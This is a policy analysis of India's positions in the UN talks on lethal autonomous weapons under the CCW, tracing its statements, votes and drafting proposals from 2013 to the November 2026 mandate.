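# India's positions on lethal autonomous weapons in the UN talks in Geneva

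## The Geneva talks and India's part in them

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are, roughly, weapons that can find and attack a target without human intervention, though governments disagree about which systems the term covers. Diplomats have discussed them since 2014 at the United Nations in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and India has taken part throughout. India wants the discussion to stay in that forum and has so far considered a binding treaty premature. An Indian ambassador chaired the talks in the years when they produced most of the Guiding Principles, their best-known text.

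### How the CCW works

The CCW dates from 1980. The convention itself contains mostly general and procedural articles, and the rules about weapons are in five separate protocols. These cover weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Each member state chooses which protocols to join, so a rule can exist within the CCW without binding every member. A protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have notified their consent, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). At that time, 123 states belonged to the convention but only 91 to the protocol on explosive remnants.

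Members decide by consensus, which in practice means that any one of them can block a decision. Wareham (2014) pointed out in *Report on Activities* that a single government could have stopped the November 2013 agreement to hold a first meeting on autonomous weapons. (Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban.) Any member can also block a meeting's agenda, an expert group's mandate, the wording of its report or the text of a protocol. A government that dislikes a draft protocol can avoid its obligations by declining to join, but the veto also gives it a say over whether the protocol exists at all and what other states can later cite as the accepted standard.

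India's disarmament ambassador in Geneva told the other members that India was party to the convention, its five protocols and the amended Article 1, which extends the older protocols to civil wars (Varma, 2013, *Statement by Ambassador D.B. Venkatesh Varma*). The Permanent Mission of India (2017) repeated this.

India is not a party to Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Its Article 36 requires parties, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Some governments treat these reviews as the main safeguard against unlawful autonomous weapons. The treaty does not require India to conduct them, and lawyers disagree over whether customary law, which binds states without their signature, does. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016) records that at the April 2016 meeting the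 Indian delegation observed that not all states conduct reviews, and asked those that do how many times they had rejected a weapon. The question concerned the weakness of the safeguard, which is that each government judges its own weapons and need not publish the result.

### The informal meetings and India's first statements

In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on "lethal autonomous robots" to the Human Rights Council. By November the CCW's members had agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting on the subject. India first spoke on the topic on 30 October 2013, and two weeks later its representative, Varma, backed "a discussion mandate" without prejudging any viewpoint. Informal meetings followed in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016.

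According to Wareham's summary, the Indian delegation called the 2014 meeting "a test case for CCW's ability to respond to emerging technology" at its opening. The delegation also said that some of the countries developing autonomous weapons were active supporters of the CCW, which "leads to interesting questions". It said one approach was to check the weapons against existing law and consider a ban or a moratorium. Wareham still listed India among the states whose statements did not reveal a national position. That seems right, because India only mentioned a ban as an option, while Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan asked for one that week.

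India's own texts from these years show its concerns more clearly. In November 2014, *Statement by Ambassador D.B. Venkatesh Varma* (Varma, 2014) argued that members should assess how the spread of LAWS would affect international security, as well as whether the weapons are compatible with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war. India hoped for stronger controls on armed conflict "in a manner that does not widen the technology gap amongst states". It also wanted an outcome that would not encourage governments to settle disputes by force just because one side could expect fewer casualties, or shield the use of such weapons from "the dictates of public conscience". *Statement by PR to CD at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (Varma, 2015) repeated these concerns in April 2015, and *Statement by Ambassador D.B. Venkatesh Varma* (Varma, 2015) repeated them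 nearly word for word that November.

The worry about easier resort to force is that soldiers' deaths make war politically harder for a government, so one that can send machines instead may go to war sooner. Pakistan made much the same argument in May 2014 and concluded that states should ban the weapons through a new protocol. India did not reach that conclusion. In April 2015 Varma described the issues as "complex questions with no easy answers" and advised against jumping to definitive conclusions, but conceded that nobody could ignore "the inexorable march of technology".

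The phrase about the technology gap is harder to interpret. It could express a fear of the weapons, which rich states would have first. But in Varma's sentence it is the *controls* that must not widen the gap, which suggests a fear of rules that let advanced states keep what they have while others stay behind. A later analysis from the Indian think tank IDSA, *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, supports the second reading. It argues that India cannot accept a legal framework that favours technologically more advanced nations, including China, and compares this with India's refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India probably had both fears.

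By 2016 the Indian delegation was openly suspicious of how others framed the debate. According to Wareham's notes, it declined to define LAWS and called the proposed definitions "self-serving" because they sought to "prohibit or whitewash" the weapons. It proposed that members first settle the scope of the discussion, and said it was unclear whether the CCW's purpose was prevention or regulation. It also asked members to consider wars between comparable militaries, where it saw a "high predisposition towards escalation" if both sides used LAWS. This is a concrete concern for India, which has two nuclear-armed neighbours. The remarks come from a campaign's notes of the debate, so their exact wording deserves less weight than that of Varma's texts.

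### Gill's chairmanship and the Guiding Principles

In December 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference made the talks formal by creating a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all members. It named Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India as the group's chair. The conference had planned ten days of meetings for 2017, but the group met for only one week, in November. Gill chaired it again in 2018.

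The Guiding Principles grew out of those two years. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running summary of the group's reports, describes how they developed. In 2017 the experts concluded that IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy, and that the group's work should not hamper civilian research. In 2018 they turned conclusions like these into a list of possible principles. In 2019, under another chair, they added one on human-machine interaction, and that November the CCW's members endorsed all eleven principles.

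None of the eleven is binding. In substance they run as follows:

- IHL continues to apply fully to all weapons systems, including LAWS.
- Humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.
- Human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with the law. It may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, and the right kind and amount depend on the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.
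- States must ensure accountability, including by operating the systems within a responsible chain of human command and control.
- States must determine, in line with their obligations, whether international law would prohibit a new weapon.
- Developers and buyers should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists.
- Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.
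- States should consider how the technology might help to uphold IHL.
- Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human.
- Policy measures should not hamper progress in, or access to, peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- The CCW offers an appropriate framework for the issue, because it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations.

The list does not define LAWS or forbid any particular weapon, which helps explain why everyone could accept it. Some items are also weaker than they appear. *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons*, an article in the Indian journal *Seminar*, links the principle on new weapons to Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. But the principle refers only to obligations states already have, so it adds none for India, which is not a party to the protocol.

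The record supports the claim that Gill, an Indian diplomat, helped to make the eleven principles possible, but it does not show that they were Indian policy. He steered the drafting of the first principles as chair. A chair works for the whole group and looks for wording that no member will block, while national delegations argue their governments' cases. Every other member, including the United States and Russia, had to consent to the result. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, treats the chairmanship as a national role when it credits India with being instrumental in leading the group towards the principles. India has since found that the principles suit it, and cites them often.

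### From the principles to the mandate of November 2026

From 2018 the group had four broad options to consider: a legally binding treaty, a political declaration, further work on human-machine interaction and existing law, and no new legal measures. Its progress slowed after 2019. It could not agree on substantive conclusions in 2020 or 2021, and in 2022 it produced only a short report, according to Digital Watch.

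In 2023 the CCW's members got around the deadlock by telling the group to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements are paragraphs that could later go into a treaty or a non-binding declaration. States that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could therefore work on the same text and postpone their main dispute.

Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired this phase and, in the second session of 2024, introduced a "rolling text", a draft of the elements that the chair revised as delegations commented. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists later versions from December 2025 and June 2026. The group adopted the elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. They consist of a characterisation of LAWS, the application of IHL, a requirement for control and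 human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility and accountability.

Delegates assessed the outcome differently when they met a few days later to prepare the next review conference, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result". Austria, judging the text against the treaty it wanted, complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental last-minute changes by a few delegations. India described the elements as "a strong and carefully balanced foundation" and said that they "build upon and concretize" the Guiding Principles, so it saw the 2026 text as a continuation of the work of 2018 and 2019.

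The Seventh Review Conference, held from 16 to 21 November 2026, had to decide the next step. The fullest account, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), is by an open supporter of a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. both were gone. The conference agreed on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

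Løvold regards this as a failure, and the majority did give up most of what it had asked for. The new mandate is still firmer than the previous one in one respect, because the group must now produce an instrument rather than only elements of one. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports the 2028 target and also that the agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding. Any member can still block the instrument or its adoption as a protocol.

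### India's premises about technology

India set out the assumptions behind its position most fully in *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a working paper dated 16 May 2025, during the work on the rolling text. In it, India accepts that LAWS "raise legitimate legal and ethical questions" and that international humanitarian law applies fully to past, present and future weapons. India also calls the Guiding Principles a strong foundation for any framework.

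India starts from the premise that technology is "value-neutral", in itself neither good nor bad, legal nor illegal, and concludes that states should not stigmatise a technology for fear of its misuse. It argues that regulation should cover only the use and effects of a weapons system, not its component technologies, and that nobody should restrict access to technology for peaceful and developmental purposes. In a statement to the experts, the Permanent Mission of India said that emerging technologies can reduce poverty and improve lives, above all in developing countries. Many of the technologies in an autonomous weapon also have civilian uses, so regulating them could do damage well outside the military.

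The protocol on blinding lasers, which India has joined, is a useful test of this reasoning. IDSA cites it in support of India's position because it prohibits a weapon for its effect on eyesight and does not restrict lasers in general. But the states that agreed it in 1995 still banned a kind of weapon pre-emptively. One can accept that technology is neutral and still want to ban a particular weapon made from it. The premise is a good argument against controls on software or sensors, but it does little to weaken the case for banning some autonomous weapons.

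India's other premise is that emerging technologies "could potentially improve compliance" with IHL, because more precise targeting could reduce collateral damage and civilian deaths. The idea had been in the talks from the beginning. According to Wareham, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued at the 2014 meeting that machines might one day behave more ethically in war than human soldiers, while also supporting a moratorium in the meantime. India words the claim cautiously and offers no trial or example to support it. Precision also meets only part of what IHL requires. The attacker must choose a lawful target, and a precise weapon can still kill a farmer it has mistaken for a fighter.

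The paper's emphasis differs from that of Varma's statements ten years earlier. In 2014 and 2015 India treated the prospect of fewer casualties as a temptation to go to war, but in 2025 it presented fewer casualties as a benefit. These positions are compatible, because Varma meant losses on the side that owns the weapons, while the paper refers to civilians. The earlier concern about the technology gap remains in the demand for access to peaceful technology, but the paper does not mention the fear that such weapons would make governments more willing to use force.

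## Where rules should be made and whether they should bind

India still prefers the CCW and has not yet supported negotiating a binding treaty on LAWS. But in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, it went from voting against on LAWS in 2023 to voting in favour in 2025.

### India's case for the CCW

India's standard argument is that the CCW balances military necessity with humanitarian concerns. Ray (2024) developed this argument in *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, delivered for India on 4 March that year. Ray observed that armed forces appeared to be using weapons with autonomous characteristics on an unprecedented scale, and argued that a credible discussion of prohibitions "needs to be connected to this military reality". A government at war is unlikely to give up a useful weapon because of a text whose drafters ignored why it is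 useful.

In September 2026 India told the states preparing the Review Conference that the CCW brings together "major military powers alongside a wider membership", according to the United Nations transcript. The convention's 128 members include the United States, Russia and China. A treaty made elsewhere would mostly bind states without the most advanced weapons if those three stayed out.

India also fears competing rules. Ray compared the danger to an internet split by firewalls and to fragmented trade and finance, and warned against "generating parallel sets of rules". If a hundred states adopted a strict treaty in New York while the CCW kept a looser text, armies fighting in the same war could answer to different standards, and each government could cite whichever text suited it. India's statement to the CCW's annual meeting (2024) added that dealing with LAWS inside the convention would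 strengthen the convention.

Many governments accept India's reasoning about the forum, including some that, unlike India, want a treaty. In one speech at the September 2026 meeting, South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate and cautioned against moving the discussions outside the CCW. Brazil wanted a new CCW protocol.

### The price of consensus

The major powers are comfortable in the CCW partly because they can block what they dislike there. Panama complained in September 2026 that members had turned consensus into "a power of a veto", and Sri Lanka said consensus should not be an obstacle to progress, according to the United Nations transcript of the general debate. Stop Killer Robots asked for a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none" in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024).

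They have evidence for this. The *CCW Report*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation that monitors the talks, records that the CCW's annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate. In September 2026 Russia would not confirm the rules of procedure unless non-governmental organisations spoke only on their specialities and did not accuse member states. Two months later, Russian objections helped to remove the word "negotiate" from the group's new mandate.

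The consensus rule means the CCW can adopt only a text that even its most reluctant member will accept. It has still allowed some progress, since every member accepted the elements of September 2026. South Korea and the United States took that as proof that the CCW works, but Panama and Switzerland, like Austria, regretted that important provisions had been lost in the negotiations.

Panama and Palestine suggested working within the convention by using Article 8, which lets a majority of members call a conference to consider a new protocol. No single state could then veto holding the conference, although the participants would still have to settle how to take decisions.

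### Building on the Guiding Principles

India wants further work to start from the 2019 Guiding Principles. Ray said that they contain "a powerful norm" that LAWS are not exempt from the limits in IHL, and India repeated this in August and November 2024. This norm restates existing law. The principles also endorse the CCW as the forum and are not binding, so they suit a state that wants light rules made in Geneva.

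India said, fairly, in September 2026 that the new elements "build upon and concretize" the principles. The elements are more specific, particularly on human control and on measures to reduce risk. India also proposed that governments use the group to explain how they apply both texts at home. That would put some pressure on them to apply the texts, but it would not make either one legally binding.

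### India's view of a binding instrument

At the early informal meetings, India mentioned a ban or a moratorium as one possible approach and advised against firm conclusions. By 2023 it preferred a political declaration, which is a public promise without legal force. In *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, Ray (2023) told the group on 6 March that India supported one "based on the Guiding Principles".

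Four days later, Ray explained the hesitation in *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at Group of Governmental Experts* (Ray, 2023). He doubted that there was "a critical mass of agreement on substance" for a framework. India needed time to put the proposals to its technical, military and legal experts and to consult businesses and research institutions. It would not promise to decide "in a compressed time frame", and it was not certain that consultations between the formal sessions would add anything. This was partly an argument about capacity, which is a real constraint for many delegations, but it was also an argument for delay, since India could hardly expect agreement to come sooner while doubting the value of extra meetings.

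Ray spoke directly about a treaty on 4 March 2024, saying that India "favours legally binding instruments" in arms control and disarmament as a matter of principle, but that "much more work is required before meaningful negotiations can commence". Ray said India could support a politically binding instrument in the meantime. The August *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) repeated that offer and gave priority to agreeing on what LAWS are. In November India declined to prejudge the outcome of the talks.

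At least officially, then, India objects to the timing. It did not tell the group how much agreement would be enough, so its condition is hard to test. The 2026 elements include the first agreed characterisation of LAWS, which India had requested for years, but India still did not ask for negotiations.

India's position also differs from that of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries that India helped found and belongs to. In a 2018 working paper, the movement called for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. India's general support for binding instruments is compatible with that call, but its refusal to start negotiating is not. The movement's papers do not commit its members individually, so India's national statements are the better guide to its policy.

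### What India would accept

India's position on the content of the rules has changed more than its position on their legal form. In its *Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS* (2025), India supported a prohibition on using LAWS that are fully autonomous and cannot comply with IHL. "Fully autonomous" here means that the system identifies, selects and engages targets without human approval or supervision. India repeated this position in its working paper of May 2025 and proposed that states regulate the use of all other LAWS. Diplomats call this combination a two-tier approach, and many supporters of a treaty also want a version of it.

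India would leave much of the rest to each government. States would implement the regulations "in accordance with national policies and requirements". They would voluntarily adopt technical safeguards such as automatic deactivation, testing and certification, training for operators and commanders, and periodic technical reviews.

India asked the chair to replace "should" with "states are encouraged to" in the measures to reduce risk, although "should" was already weaker than "shall", the usual word for a duty in a treaty. India described these measures as secondary to the main obligations and suggested that their section could include ideas on which delegations disagreed, such as traceability and explainability, which concern whether people can reconstruct and understand what a system did. India was willing to mention these two concepts there on the understanding that they were not obligations.

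The proposed ban would add little, because it covers only weapons that nobody can use lawfully, and IHL already forbids their use. It might remove doubt and prompt governments to check their arsenals, but under India's scheme each government would still decide whether its own weapons complied. Palestine asked for a ban that would change the law by prohibiting autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and all those that target human beings.

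Supporters of a treaty also argue that existing law leaves gaps. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" if states do not agree on common rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop IHL, similarly warned in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that the "unconstrained development and use" of autonomous weapons poses serious legal and ethical problems. The ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General have jointly called for negotiations on a binding instrument.

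Some of the best evidence of gaps in existing law comes from governments that are more cautious about a treaty. The United States said in September 2026 that the group still had to clarify how existing rules apply to lethal autonomous weapons and when states should review a modified system. France added to this list the limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters and how accountability would work in practice. If experts from the leading military powers could not settle these questions in three years, it is hard to argue that existing law already answers them. This does not show that only a treaty can answer them, and the United States wanted more expert work instead.

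### The votes in the General Assembly

General Assembly resolutions on weapons do not bind states, but a majority can use them to start talks outside Geneva. States negotiated the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons this way, without India or any other nuclear-armed state. India therefore had reason to watch even modest resolutions on LAWS closely.

In November 2023 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists the opponents as Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia; China abstained. The sponsors had asked only for a report by the Secretary-General on the views of states and other organisations. The most likely explanation for India's vote is its concern about parallel rules, which Ray warned about four months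 later.

India abstained in November 2024, when the committee adopted a second resolution by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots noted that the sponsors had taken care to support the Geneva group's mandate. But the resolution also set up two days of consultations in New York, partly to discuss subjects the Geneva group had not covered in detail. Representatives of 96 states attended the consultations in May 2025.

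On 6 November 2025 India voted in committee for the General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, record of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). In its explanation of vote (2025), India thanked the sponsors for their efforts "to accommodate our concerns" but did not say what those concerns were.

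The changes to the text suggest why India voted for it. The sponsors dropped the New York consultations and merely encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges". They also called on the CCW's members to complete the elements in Geneva, "with a view to future negotiation". India could accept that phrase more easily than a mandate, because it sets no date and does not specify a treaty. Even so, the text India supported still anticipated negotiations and noted the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots regretted the changes.

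India said it abstained on one paragraph of the preamble because the application of human rights law is not a subject for the committee. India's explanation of its vote on military AI (2025), from the same session, gives a broader reason: India "does not accept obligations arising out of international human rights law in armed ...". The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that human rights protections do not simply cease in wartime. The disagreement matters for LAWS because human rights law generally restricts killing more tightly than the law of war does.

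The committee voted again in 2026, and 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That total does not show how India voted.

### The mandate after 2026

In September 2026 India asked the Review Conference to endorse the elements and to give the group enough time "to continue deliberations in a structured and systematic manner". It wanted members to decide the details by consensus and to avoid "parallel mandates", and it did not ask for negotiations.

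Earlier that morning, Austria had said that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". Switzerland also thought that more discussion would fall short of what the issue required. Panama proposed limiting the group to five days of meetings if it was only going to repeat itself. Brazil recalled that 47 states had asked to use the group's results as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier.

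India's request was closer to that of the United States, which also wanted time for further expert work and voluntary exchanges about national practice. But the United States was open to developing an instrument, and it proposed more annual sessions and specialised subgroups. Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions" and saw no convincing case for any new prohibitions or restrictions. India agreed with Russia about the forum but had already accepted a limited ban.

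By the middle of the Review Conference in November, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. CNA attributed the weaker final agreement to opposition from large arms producers "like the US, Russia and Israel", while Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) emphasised Russia's role. No statement by India from that week has been found. India's acceptance of the outcome is weak evidence of what it wanted, because consensus required every member, including the disappointed majority, not to block the text.

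### The landmine precedent

Landmines are the closest test of these arguments because states made two sets of rules for them. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Governments that wanted a complete ban negotiated one outside the CCW, and more than 160 states eventually joined the resulting 1997 treaty. India joined the amended protocol but not the treaty.

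India defends the protocol because it takes account of the "legitimate defence requirements" of states, especially those with long borders. India says it wants to eliminate anti-personnel mines eventually, once affordable alternatives can do the same defensive job. It attends meetings of the ban treaty as an observer, and in November 2025 it abstained on the General Assembly's resolution about the treaty.

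The protocol did affect India, which has not joined the ban treaty. By its own account, India stopped producing mines that detectors cannot find and made all its existing anti-personnel mines detectable. Events in Europe also lend some support to India's position. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the ban treaty because they feared Russia, which suggests that governments may leave a ban when they feel threatened.

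The same history weakens India's warning about parallel rules. The protocol and the treaty have coexisted for almost three decades, and India still praises the protocol. The majority could not have obtained a complete ban by waiting for consensus, and the ban they adopted for themselves did not deprive India of the rules it preferred.

The protocol is also legally binding. If it is India's model for LAWS, India has no reason to object to a binding instrument unless it gives too little weight to India's defence needs. India says its obligations under the protocol included ending production of one kind of mine, but for LAWS it wants rules only on use.

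A separate treaty on LAWS might achieve less than the ban on anti-personnel mines did. Those mines are simple and old, and many armies could manage without them, but the major powers expect autonomous weapons to give them a significant advantage. If they rejected the treaty, other states' disapproval would probably influence them less than it did over mines. The treaty would still bind the states that joined.

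The think tank IDSA infers that India is motivated by a fear of rules that would favour China and other advanced states. Ray's statements and the 2025 working paper do not mention China, and refer only to "differing security realities" or to the need for access to technology. But the inference fits India's conduct on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. India subscribes to the treaty's aims and says that its own export controls already meet them, but it has not joined.

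## Which weapons and activities the rules should cover

India would apply new rules only to the use of a small class of autonomous weapons. It described this class in statements to the GGE in March 2025 and in its working paper that May. The elements the group adopted in September 2026 cover more weapons than India proposed, although India got some of the wording it wanted.

Governments have argued for years over how to define lethal autonomous weapons, because the definition determines which weapons any later ban or restriction can cover. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, still listed the definition among the main disagreements after the group's September 2025 session.

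### India's definition

A weapon has to meet all of these conditions to fall under the rules India proposed:

- Its makers designed it to be lethal, and its users employ it in a way that has a lethal effect.
- It identifies, selects and engages a target with no human in or on the loop for any of the three functions. If a person has to approve one of them, or can watch and step in, the weapon falls outside.
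- Its makers designed it for use against humans.
- It is neither an uncrewed vehicle nor a weapon already in use with a human in or on the loop.

The condition about humans comes from India's May working paper, which attributes the legal and ethical questions mainly to "the delegation of life and death decisions to machines" and the effect on human dignity. Using a machine to destroy an unoccupied radar station does not delegate a life and death decision to it.

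The exclusions are harder to interpret. In March India mentioned drones and remotely piloted vehicles as examples of systems that have some autonomy but do not reach its threshold. On that reading the exclusion is redundant, because those systems already fail the other conditions. The May paper excludes uncrewed vehicles without this explanation. Taken literally, this would exempt even a drone that finds and attacks people on its own, and would leave the rules very little to cover. India probably meant to exclude only vehicles that fall below its autonomy threshold, as it explained in March.

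The exclusion of weapons "already in use" with a human in or on the loop is similarly unclear. The definition leaves out any supervised weapon, old or new, so the exclusion matters only if the owner later lets the weapon run unsupervised. India did not say whether the exclusion would still apply then.

Four hypothetical weapons show how the conditions work:

- A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. If an operator approves each strike, it is outside India's definition, even if software found and proposed the target.
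- An air-defence gun fires automatically at incoming missiles while a person watches and can stop it. It is outside because of the person on the loop, and also because its makers designed it to hit missiles.
- A munition searches a set area for military vehicles and attacks them without further contact with its operator. Nobody is in or on the loop and the crews may well die, but its makers designed it against vehicles. It is probably outside, unless India counts a vehicle with people in it as a human target.
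- The same munition carries software that looks for people. This one is inside, provided that it is used lethally and that India does not treat it as an uncrewed vehicle.

Munitions that search for and attack vehicles are the hardest case for India. A strike on a truck kills the people inside even if the software was looking for trucks rather than people. The weapon may also hit the wrong truck, or the right one at the wrong time. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while but returned to purely civilian use before the strike.

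The ICRC agrees with India that autonomous weapons aimed at people raise special problems. It wants to ban them because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. India would leave autonomous weapons aimed at objects out of the rules, but the ICRC would allow them to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars.

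India's condition that a weapon must have a lethal effect in use might also exclude a munition that targets people but only wounds them. Norway objected to similar Russian and Chinese proposals in August 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the automatic transcript of the group's final session. Norway pointed out that nobody could then tell whether a weapon was covered until someone had fired it, whereas a commander needs to know beforehand. It also doubted that governments could prove design intent, since makers design most weapons to produce a physical effect that can serve several purposes.

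### Use, development and components

India also wants to limit which activities the rules cover. In March 2025, several delegations wanted the draft to regulate the "development and use" of the weapons. India replied that IHL governs conduct in armed conflict, so new rules should apply only to the actual operation of a weapon. It argued that duties at the design stage would be hard to fulfil, would stigmatise technology, and would "stall innovation and hamper R&D".

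India conceded that existing law applies to a weapon's whole life cycle, including its design and development. It also supported identifying measures that governments could put into their own guidelines for those stages. But it opposes a new international obligation that would begin before anyone uses the weapon.

The legal part of this argument is weaker than the practical part. India itself allowed for an exception where a treaty specifically restricts development, and a new protocol could be such a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which India has joined, prohibits developing and producing chemical weapons as well as using them. IHL does not prevent states from doing the same for autonomous weapons, though they may have good reasons not to.

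The practical objection is that some of a weapon's most important properties are fixed before it reaches a soldier. Engineers choose the training data for a recognition system, and testers find out how often, and in what weather, it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. A commander can choose where to send the weapon and for how long, but cannot tell its error rate by looking at it or repair its software during an operation.

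A rule on use therefore depends on work done before the weapon is used. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's draft of 18 December, would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. Nobody can comply with that without good test results. A July 2026 draft required testing in realistic and variable conditions, and targeting functions that are adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC asked states to keep these requirements because they help armies comply with IHL in practice.

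India could answer that a rule on use already gives governments a reason to test, since armies don't want to buy weapons they can't lawfully use. India also favours "rigorous testing and evaluation" as a voluntary measure. This may be enough to get a careful government to test its weapons in peacetime, but it is less likely to be enough when a government is losing a war and has a promising prototype.

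India also wants a weapon's design to help decide whether the rules cover it, but does not want the rules to regulate design. These positions are compatible, because the rules can identify a weapon by its design and impose duties only on its use. But someone would still have to examine how the makers developed the weapon, so they would still face some legal scrutiny or uncertainty.

India's argument about components is stronger. In August 2026 the draft definition referred to "technological components", and India objected that these are not weapons in themselves and have more peaceful uses than military ones. It wanted a separate paragraph based on the Guiding Principle that protects peaceful uses, according to the United Nations transcript. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, replied that the principles remained valid but that drafting elements of an instrument was a somewhat different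 exercise. However, the definition covered only a combination of components with a weapon, so a camera or a navigation chip on its own would not count as a regulated weapon.

### "Civilians" and "non-combatants"

The draft rules prohibited using LAWS to attack civilians and civilian objects. In March 2025, India asked to replace these terms with "non-combatants" and "non-military objectives", because civilians now take part in hostilities and in "grey-zone warfare", meaning hostile acts short of open war.

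Treaty law already covers civilians who fight. Additional Protocol I, to which India is not a party, defines civilians as roughly everyone outside the armed forces and requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A farmer who fires at a patrol is a lawful target while doing so, but in principle is protected again after going home for good.

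"Non-combatant" has no comparable definition. In everyday English it means someone who is not fighting, which is presumably what India meant, but in the Hague Regulations of 1907 it means a member of the armed forces who does not fight. Lawyers also generally reserve "combatant" for members of armed forces, so on a strict reading a civilian who fights is still a non-combatant. India's wording could therefore protect civilians who fight, even though it was meant to exclude them.

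If everyone adopted the everyday meaning instead, protection would depend more on what a person seems to be doing, and the presumption in favour of civilian status might be lost. That would be risky with a weapon that relies on sensors to interpret behaviour. The proposed replacement for "civilian objects" matters less, because Additional Protocol I already defines these as all objects that are not military objectives. The chair did not adopt the proposal, and the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 still prohibited attacks on "individual civilians or civilian objects".

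### From the December 2025 draft to the 2026 elements

The December draft described a LAWS as a combination of weapons and components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in these tasks. The draft matched India's position on one important point, that a system had to perform all three functions. Norway, which had wanted identification to be an alternative criterion, called the change a big concession. Italy and others also supported the three-part test, so India was not solely responsible for it.

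On most other points the draft was broader than India's definition. A weapon could count as a LAWS even if a human had set the parameters of its targets, and even if it only damaged objects or injured people. The draft did not require that the weapon be designed for use against humans, and it did not exclude uncrewed vehicles, though it allowed some types of weapon to be excluded later.

On 31 August 2026 India "insisted" on adding "with lethal force" after the word "target". In exchange, it was willing to delete the paragraph on injury and damage to objects. In den Bosch added the three words that afternoon but kept the paragraph. According to the UN transcript of the meeting, he said he needed the words to get consensus. Panama asked whether a weapon would escape the definition if a civilian lost a limb and survived. South Korea answered that the words described what a weapon could do,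 whatever happened in a particular attack. Australia had read them the same way earlier that afternoon.

India thus got its phrase into the draft, but not the meaning it gave to lethality in 2025. India had said then that a weapon must be able to kill and must also have a lethal effect when used. Most supporters of the phrase required only that the weapon could kill.

India's position on design was weaker. It said that "designed to" would be more appropriate than "can", but that this was not a red line. China went further, proposing to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It gave the example of a system that marks targets or lights up a battlefield and might kill someone in extreme circumstances, which is a reasonable objection to a test based only on capability. In den Bosch replied with the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which armies found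 was also an excellent anti-tank weapon. Switzerland had warned that morning that a design test would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose.

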